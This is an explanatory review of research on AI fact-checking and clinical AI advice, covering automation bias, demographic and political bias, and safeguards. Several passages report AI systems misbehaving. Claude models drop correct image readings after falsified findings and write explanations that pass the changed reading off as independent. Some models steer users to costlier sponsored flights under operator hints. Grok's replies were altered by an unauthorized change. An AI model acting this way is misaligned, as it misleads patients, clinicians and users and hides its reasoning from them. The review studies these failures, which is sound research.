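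Reliance on published checks also makes a chatbot less useful as a second opinion. Someone who doubts PolitiFact's verdict and asks ChatGPT may get PolitiFact's verdict back, including any mistake in it. The source is often hard to trace. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

A better test would save every answer a chatbot gives before publication, including the correct ones, which Full Fact's list of errors leaves out. It would then score all the answers once fact-checkers had reached independent verdicts.

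Chatbots may also reduce the supply of human work they depend on, such as the Community Notes that Grok draws on when it answers. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used earlier participation in Community Notes to estimate how many notes users would have requested, written and rated if Grok had not launched on X. In the three months after the launch, users did less of all three than estimated. Something else may have caused part of the fall. Renault and colleagues suspect that people use the bots in place of Community Notes, but say their own data can't establish a cause.

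## How AI verdicts change what readers and reviewers believe

A wrong verdict from a chatbot does harm only if someone believes it. In a 2026 experiment, readers' trust in headlines moved towards the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. An earlier experiment seemed to show something different, because people who read ChatGPT's verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines.

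### ChatGPT and forty headlines

The earlier experiment is by the team that later tested chatbots on PolitiFact's claims. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In March 2023, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's opinion of each one, and a third could click to see it. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web search.

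ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and the other two unsure. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true, with four labeled false and 13 unsure.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's verdicts than among people who saw none (95% confidence interval from 10.0 lower to 0.9 higher). The verdicts therefore did not measurably improve discernment and may have reduced it.

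Two kinds of verdict made beliefs less accurate. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it was 12.8 points lower than in the group without verdicts. When ChatGPT gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief was 9.1 points higher. In its unsure verdicts, ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, which readers may have taken as mild support.

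Every participant judged all 40 headlines, so the contribution of these six can be calculated. They account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The verdicts on the other 34 headlines, 21 of them correct, barely changed discernment.

Later results suggest why ChatGPT's correct verdicts helped so little. In spring 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed new participants correct fact-checks written by one of the researchers. Discernment was 18 points higher than in the group without fact-checks, almost entirely because belief in true headlines was 15.6 points higher. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines and was most accurate on the false ones, where even correct fact-checks made little difference.

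This comparison doesn't show that people trust a human fact-check more than the same verdict from ChatGPT, because the fact-checks differed in more than their source. The human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT was right about only 21. The human fact-checks also described the publisher's reputation, and participants saw them a year later than ChatGPT's.

Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts opened slightly more than half of them on average. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, belief was 29 points higher when participants had opened the verdict than when they hadn't. The verdicts probably didn't cause this difference. People may have clicked on headlines they already believed and then ignored the verdict. Users of X also choose which posts to ask Grok about, so comparing users who ask with users who don't could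 mislead in the same way.

### Verdicts from newer chatbots

Later experiments found that AI fact-checks do change beliefs. Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans alongside their study of Grok and Perplexity. Reading an LLM's fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

Professional fact-checks can change what people believe and share. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. The labels reduced sharing by more than 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

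When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, but naming Perplexity did not divide them. Grok's replies on X always carry its name, so the divided response is probably closer to what happens there, and an accurate verdict may not settle an argument if only one side accepts it.

Republicans do not seem to reject AI fact-checks in general. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed containing true and false political statements. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), fact-checking worked on them, "especially if done by AI". The experiment measured engagement with posts, which is not the same as belief in them.

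In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo reported what happens when a chatbot takes a political side. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, while the other used right-leaning outlets and principles. They also instructed both to cite fact-checking organisations where possible.

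In one experiment, 412 Americans used both chatbots, and in another, 293 chose one of the two. Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
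| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference overall. But among people who used both chatbots, a correct verdict raised trust in a true headline less when the headline and the chatbot were both far from the participant's own views. This pattern did not appear for false headlines. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

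But the chatbots differed more in their sources and language than in their verdicts. Depending on the experiment and the type of headline, the left-leaning one was right 88% to 91% of the time and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%. The results mainly show that people accept correct verdicts from a chatbot with the opposite political leaning. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a chatbot's owner made it give false verdicts in favour of one party.

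### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped readers when ChatGPT had not. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, whereas ChatGPT had neither. Their headlines were all less than six months old, while those in the earlier study varied widely in age. Their participants could also question the chatbot, whereas DeVerna's participants saw a fixed answer.

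Greater accuracy is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. If He's participants had received ChatGPT's 2023 verdicts and had responded to each kind as people who used both chatbots did, their trust in true headlines would have fallen by an average of 0.46 points, mostly because of the 13 unsure answers, and their trust in false headlines by 0.75 points. Even these verdicts would have widened the gap between the two, helping people tell true headlines from false ones.

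The way each team measured belief may explain some of the remaining difference. A person whose trust in a headline falls from 5 to 4 has responded to the fact-check, but might still answer "yes" when asked whether the headline is accurate. Participants in He's study also rated each headline twice with a required chatbot conversation in between, and no group gave a second rating without one. Some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. DeVerna and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

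The wording of uncertain answers may also matter. The label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of He's experiments, whereas ChatGPT's vaguer answers raised belief in them. However, ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the difference could come from those headlines rather than the wording.

### Persuasion and automation bias

Only responses to wrong verdicts can measure automation bias, because a reader who believes a correct verdict has not made an error, even if they accepted it without thinking. The relevant rows in He's table are therefore true headlines called false and false headlines called true. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election, in which an LLM with safeguards to keep its information accurate moved their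 beliefs towards the truth. This shows that the LLM was persuasive, but not whether people would also have believed it when it was wrong.

Even a careful reader will believe some wrong verdicts. Suppose someone thinks a headline is 60% likely to be true, and a chatbot that is right about 90% of all headlines calls it false. With no other evidence, the reader should lower their estimate to about 14%. If the headline turns out to be true, the reader was misled but did not trust the chatbot too much. One mistaken decision is therefore weak evidence of bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points.

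People show automation bias more clearly when they follow wrong verdicts as readily as right ones despite having the means to tell them apart. Participants in He's study could ask the chatbot further questions and look at its sources, yet a "false" verdict lowered their trust in a headline slightly more when the verdict was wrong than when it was right. This may be partly because they trusted true headlines more at the start, so their trust had more room to fall.

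Participants were more discerning about "true" verdicts, which raised trust in false headlines at most half as much as in true ones. Trust in false headlines started lower and had more room to rise, so the difference in starting points can't explain this. But the chatbots made few errors, possibly on unusual headlines, so the comparison is less reliable than one in which researchers randomly choose which verdicts are wrong.

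### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Comparing people who had AI help with people who had none can show how many errors the AI caused. In summer 2023, Si, Goyal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short explanations of why claims were true or false (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). The claims came from a game in which players use facts from Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool each other. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims.

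Si and colleagues split the participants into five groups of 16. One group had no help, one read ten passages from Wikipedia, one read a single explanation by GPT-3.5, one read both the passages and the explanation, and one read GPT-3.5's arguments for each side. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when the single explanation had reached the right answer and when it had not.

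| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation gave the wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who judged the same claims without help, so the explanations raised the error rate by only about 14 points. Si and colleagues call this difference significant, but with 16 people in each group it is borderline. Their averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 31 points lower accuracy to 3 points higher. There is stronger evidence that people are less accurate with wrong explanations than with Wikipedia passages, where the difference is 19 points.

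Participants often said they had believed an explanation because it sounded convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was a roundabout way of saying that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make this clue rarer.

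Despite the errors, people were right overall 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. They spent one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. GPT-3.5 alone judged 78% of the claims correctly.

Whether explanations or passages help more depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. Explanations would therefore be better on average if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 5 points higher with explanations than with passages. This assumes people would respond to a better model's errors in the same way, although those errors might be harder to spot.

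Later research broadly supports Si's finding about passages. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments with a different task from Si's, in which people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences. The researchers varied whether an AI assistant displayed search results, selected evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Showing only search results and evidence avoided over-reliance, while adding verdicts and confidence scores caused it.

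People also seem to have little sense of when AI has misled them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with AI advice that was sometimes wrong, then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Average confidence was 5.80 to 5.86 when the advice was right and 5.59 to 5.76 when it was wrong, depending on the type of explanation. The type of explanation did not significantly affect their confidence or their trust in the AI.

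### Professional fact-checkers, journalists and moderators

Experiments that show professionals a mixture of right and wrong AI verdicts seem rare. Most research on professionals examines what they want from AI or how they use it. For example, *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes showing fact-checking experts an article that GPT-4o-mini had helped to write and interviewing each of them about it for an hour. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Sohrawardi and colleagues used role-play to observe how journalists work with AI tools for verifying videos.

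There is a little more evidence on content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that moderators tend to over-rely on algorithmic suggestions, but gives no rate for wrong suggestions. In *Venire* (2024), Koshy, Choi and colleagues tested a tool that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about, so that a panel can review them. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, though not necessarily more accurately. The tool also leaves the verdict to the panel, so it can't persuade moderators of a wrong one the way a chatbot can.

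The studies of lay readers show that a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more believable, and that reading the evidence directly offers some protection. Professionals may well be influenced the same way, since doctors in the dermatology study often adopted a wrong answer when a cited passage seemed to support it. But the lay studies can't show how often professionals would be misled. A reporter who covers a subject every day is more likely to know the right answer without help, and has more time and better sources than someone judging 20 claims for a small payment.

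Routine use at work could also make fact-checkers more deferential to AI. Those who seldom see a wrong verdict may check less carefully, like clinicians whose software rarely fails. None of the experiments with lay readers lasted long enough to test this.

Fact-checkers may also find it hard to defend a correct verdict against an AI's written argument. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several said they base their verdicts on evidence but struggled to explain exactly how they reach them, and one referred to "instinct". A fact-checker who can't fully explain why they doubt an AI's verdict might be persuaded by its detailed argument.

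A direct test would measure how often fact-checkers give up a right verdict after seeing a wrong one from an AI, with a control group that reconsiders its verdicts without AI. The test should also include colleagues who review the verdict. A Polish fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* said bias is less likely when several people agree. However, their agreement is weaker evidence if they have all read the same AI explanation.

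## Whether AI judges patients and political sides alike

An AI system can be right most of the time and still favour one side. Researchers test for this in medicine by giving a system the same case several times and changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's race. A large recent test of AI fact-checks on X instead used ratings from people with different politics. Results vary by model and task, and some apparent biases are no larger than a model's normal variation between runs.

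### One case, many patients

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a single phrase, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", to an emergency case and see whether the LLM's triage rating changes.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often steered Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients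 towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

Extra care can also be unfair, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract from the real illness. Some labels are medically relevant. For example, a doctor planning treatment should know that a patient has nowhere to recover. But income can't explain why one patient would need a scan and a poorer patient with the same symptoms would not.

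Newer models have not clearly improved. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same number of labels. Its decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as GPT-4o's, and seemingly more on several measures. Chinese models show similar problems, but the pattern depends on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

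Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether five models assign the same urgency to men and women. They swapped each patient's gender and first name in 9,346 records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied many of the cases for tests of AI diagnosis. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the lowest rate, and 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, the highest.

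A model can change many ratings without favouring one sex. When DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating, it gave the woman the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash, and for Nemotron it was 0.92, which is a slight tilt against men. If these ratios cover every changed pair, Gemini's 11.7% of changed ratings left women worse off in about 626 pairs and men in about 467. Nemotron was far less consistent, changing nearly four times as many ratings, with women worse off in about 1,960 pairs and men in about 2,130. The net tilt was under 2% of all pairs for both models, in opposite directions.

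DeepSeek often rated a woman as less urgent than a man with an identical record, even though its ratings matched later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women. A hospital that tested fairness only by comparing accuracy between the two groups could have missed the problem.

Hiding the patient's identity helped. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, Gemini's rating changed in only 0.5% of pairs, about as often as when they repeated a question. Its agreement with the hospital's triage ratings fell only slightly. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00, but it was 1.25 when the researchers left the age in. Hospitals can't easily hide a patient's age, because chest pain means something different at 25 than at 75.

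### Bias or random variation

The same two researchers, Young and Matthews (2026), found almost no bias in a later study of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 24 configurations. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers wrote each case in eight versions, covering four races and both sexes, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name.

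The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same symptoms, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point for 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings. When the researchers corrected only for comparisons within a single model, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more frequent opioids for Black patients.

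The evidence on opioids is less precise. For nine of the 238 differences in how often a model offered them, the data could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases judged that every patient in them should receive an opioid, and about half of the configurations offered one to nearly every White man. Bias might be easier to see in borderline cases.

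The study also shows how random variation can be mistaken for bias. Ministral-3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of pairs when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, and in 18.8% when they also changed the patient's identity. A tester who ran each version only once would have seen nearly a fifth of the decisions change and might have blamed race or sex. Random variation may also explain some of Nemotron's many changed triage ratings, since the changes were almost balanced between men and women. It does not explain Gemini's changes, because Gemini's ratings hardly changed when Young and Matthews repeated a question.

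The choice of names can also skew a test's results. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished when the comparison was with the other, Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only one name for each group, they might have reported a racial difference that was really the effect of a single name.

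These results do not refute Omar's, because the pain study did not vary income, housing or sexuality. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and sex, while other details still influence them. A hospital would need to test its own model on its own task, varying all of these details.

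### How doctors compare

Doctors do not treat patients alike either. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. That 11-point gap is slightly larger than any gap in the models' opioid offers on the 50 clinician-written cases. The comparison is rough, because real men and women may differ in ways that a pain score does not capture, while the models' patients differed only in race and sex. Young and Matthews also cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. The participants who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

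A biased doctor might also accept AI advice more readily for some patients than for others. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 American doctors and advice from GPT-4. Each doctor watched an actor describe chest pain, answered four questions, and could revise the answers after seeing the advice. Half of the doctors saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors followed the same script.

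| Patient in the video | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The gains were almost equal, so the advice barely changed the gap between the two groups. Every doctor received the same prepared advice on the first two questions, so the experiment tests how doctors respond to advice, not whether GPT-4 gives equally good advice about both patients. It also covers only one case. An earlier study with the same videos found bias in doctors' decisions, but these doctors did better with the Black woman, perhaps because they knew a researcher was watching.

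### Notes that both sides can accept

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI on the live Community Notes system between November 2025 and January 2026. Their software used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The software published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and users wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes by 42,521 people. Raters saw a label on the notes that came from AI.

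X's algorithm gives each rater a score based on past ratings, and this score corresponds closely to political leaning. Li and Bakker counted "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral raters and nearly as much higher among left-leaning raters, but the estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01.

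In their main statistical model, the AI's advantage for a rater with score *x* is

0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*².

The AI notes' advantage in ratings falls to zero at about −1.0 on the left and about 0.55 on the right, so they were more popular across most of the spectrum, but raters well to the right tended to prefer human notes. Those raters may have disliked the AI label or the sources, since the AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes much more often than human writers did. The notes themselves may also have leaned left. The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right.

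The AI notes' advantage was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating in 71% of comparisons, preferred the AI's in 15.8%, and preferred the human's in 13.2%.

X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. This is probably because AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post. Their notes arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human ones.

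A note that favoured one party would probably lose the other party's raters, so approval from both sides is some evidence that a note is even-handed. But both sides can approve a note that is false. If a note about an earthquake gives the wrong year, for example, neither side has a political reason to object. A correct note about a politician may also fail because that politician's supporters reject it.

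Li and Bakker also designed their software to win approval, telling it to look for sources from across the political spectrum. The study did not independently check whether the notes were true. Raters who were at least partly critical of a note could tag its faults, and they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human ones (15.4% against 22.3%) but incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). The AI's advantage seems to have come more from its tone and sources than from fewer mistakes. Raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones, often because the software had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

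### Why political slant is hard to measure

Even when a fact-checker treats two parties alike, supporters of both can have true complaints about it. Suppose each party makes 100 claims, and the checker catches 90% of the false ones and clears 90% of the true ones for both parties.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 40 | 20 |
| Claims the checker calls false | 42 | 26 |
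| Of those, claims that are really true | 6 (14%) | 8 (31%) |

Party A can complain that it receives far more "false" verdicts, and Party B that nearly a third of the verdicts against it are wrong, compared with one in seven for its rival. Making the checker stricter with one party would answer one complaint, but its error rates for the two parties would no longer be equal. This illustrates a general result by Chouldechova, which Young and Matthews discuss in their triage study. When groups really differ in how common something is, an imperfect system can't satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once.

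Testers could check a chatbot for political bias by attributing the same claim to speakers of different parties, much as researchers change the patient's sex in a case description. This works for a claim about unemployment, but not for "I voted against the bill", which may be true of one speaker and false of the other. A chatbot may also recognise a famous quotation and notice that it has been given the wrong speaker. Testers could instead ask readers whether an answer is slanted, as Community Notes does with its tags, but partisan readers may see an accurate answer as biased.

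A system can also favour accusers over the people they accuse. Community Notes contributors can write that a post is accurate, but X's rules let it display only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending questioned posts, and X could show none of them. If people question one party's posts more often, that party will receive more public corrections but no public confirmations, even if every displayed note is correct.

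### Who can change the verdicts

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about the television company HBO. No evidence supports the claim, according to DW's *Fact check: How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025). Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it had investigated thoroughly.

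If that explanation is right, someone inside the operation could change Grok's public replies without permission. An authorised change would be at least as easy to make. Users noticed the unauthorised change because the replies were obviously off topic. They might not have noticed a change that affected only answers about one politician or company. A newspaper's owner can influence coverage too, but usually has to work through editors and reporters who may object or resign. A change to a chatbot's instructions can alter its replies to everyone at once.

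The incident doesn't show that Grok's answers usually favor Musk's side. As Matthews pointed out, they contradicted many of his allies about the killing of Renee Good. But those answers were independent only if nobody had changed Grok's instructions, and users had no way to check that.

Commercial instructions can also alter a chatbot's advice. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to recommend a flight after hinting in the operator's instructions that one airline was a sponsor. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, although it cost about twice as much. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The table makes the price difference obvious, but a patient comparing two drugs may not know which facts to ask for. A study announced by Mount Sinai in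 November 2026 found that drug advertisements can influence AI treatment recommendations.

### Same evidence, different answer

Even without outside interference, a model may give different verdicts on identical evidence. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated trials. Models also change over time. Goh and colleagues found that ChatGPT consistently advised sending the chest pain patient to an emergency department in 2023, but in May 2024 it sometimes responded to the same prompts by recommending an urgent stress test within two or three days.

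How a hospital runs a model can affect its recommendations more than the patient's race or sex does. Across models, the share of answers that gave a White man a high opioid dose in the pain cases ranged from 6% to 93%. Young and Matthews also tested two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one on their own computer and one on a commercial service that stored the model's numbers more precisely. The commercial copy recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. The copies also differed in software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear.

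Another person's opinion can change an AI's answer too. In Everett's experiment, GPT-4 often repeated doctors' own diagnoses back to them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) reports a more direct test, in which four of Anthropic's Claude models answered a yes-or-no question about each of 20 medical images. After answering, the model received a false finding that contradicted the image, either from an image-analysis tool it could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer.

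| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. It resisted the tool mostly by ignoring it, so it would also have missed most of the tool's corrections. Sonnet 5's figure overstates its resistance because the model never used the tool in seven of the 15 cases, and so never received the false finding.

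Deferring to a radiologist is often sensible. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, a radiologist is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the radiologist is right three times out of four. But if a hospital asks the system to settle a disagreement between a radiologist and another doctor, it gains nothing when the system simply repeats the radiologist's view.

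The models' explanations did not show that their readings had changed after the false claim. Opus 5 first described one patient's diaphragm as having its normal dome shape. After reading the false claim, it described the same diaphragm as having lost that shape, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who saw only the final explanation would take it for an independent reading of the image.

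Roy and colleagues stopped this pilot at 20 cases, though they had planned to continue to 251, and all the models came from one company. The models received the tool's findings as data and the radiologist's as ordinary text, so they may have responded to the format rather than to the radiologist's authority.

A larger study found a similar weakness. AARC's *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026) explains that researchers added an invented recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries and also gave LLMs common health myths from Reddit. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that false advice misled the models more often in realistic doctors' notes than in social media conversations. Doctors' notes are usually more reliable than Reddit, so some extra trust is reasonable. The danger is that an AI may repeat a doctor's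 mistake from a patient's record as its own opinion.

### When several models agree

A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask others, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly. In the first column of figures below, their errors are independent. In the second, half of each model's errors fall on claims that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent.

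| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 90% | 87% |
| All three models agree | 52% | 73% |
| Verdict is wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 14% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, but a unanimous verdict is about nine times as likely to be wrong as it would be without shared errors. Kim and Garg's comparison of LLMs found that real models share many errors.

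This also limits what we can conclude when one chatbot confirms another. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of posts that Grok had judged. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two systems may have been right together or may have relied on the same mistaken article. Li and Bakker's software combined models from two companies, but GPT-5-mini wrote the notes from what Grok had found, so a bad source could mislead both. Li and Bakker also cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes. If those bots all miss the same misleading posts, ordinary users would have to write the missing notes.

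Consulting several models can reduce a bias only if the bias varies between them. In the *EQUITRIAGE* study, DeepSeek gave less urgent ratings to women more often than to men, and Nemotron showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, so combining their ratings might cancel part of the difference. In Omar's study, all nine models showed the same pattern across patient groups, so averaging their outputs would have preserved it.

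## Which safeguards reduce deference to wrong advice

AI models can also check each other's advice before a doctor acts on it. In a trial from June 2026, warnings based on such checks improved doctors' answers. Other safeguards show the reasons for the advice, withhold uncertain answers, or have people record their own judgment first. Any of these can backfire. A safeguard that makes doctors reject more wrong advice does little good if they also reject more right advice, so a good test measures both.

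### Warnings matched to the case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 physicians with training in LLMs. Each had six vignettes to diagnose and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

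The traffic light depended on three LLMs' ratings of how confident they were that the recommendation was right. Under the rules in the trial's registration, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. One low rating could therefore turn the light red despite two high ones. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 65% would give a red light because they average 85%.

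A warning like this tells doctors which cases to check, whereas a general reminder that AI makes mistakes does not. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which physicians had to estimate an AI's accuracy themselves, without any such warning. Their diagnoses were no more accurate than a comparison group's, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. This suggests the traffic light contributed more than the accuracy figure, but the 2026 trial always showed the two together, so it can't separate their effects.

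The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six vignettes. If the warnings made no difference to the three vignettes with correct recommendations, they raised scores on the three with flawed ones by about 15 points. If false warnings led some doctors to reject correct recommendations, the gain on the flawed cases must have been even larger.

The AI models rating the recommendations were not fully independent of the model that produced them. The registration lists the planned raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had apparently also produced the recommendations. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 could detect mistakes it would not have made itself. It would probably be less likely to detect its own mistakes, and the other two models would share some of them. The warnings may therefore work less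 well on the errors that ChatGPT makes in ordinary use.

The raters may also defer to the recommendation in front of them. Roy and colleagues gave Claude models false findings about medical images, then tried telling the models to check any automated finding against the image. With this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up a correct answer in nine of 18 cases, down from 15, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of 14, down from six. With so few cases, neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

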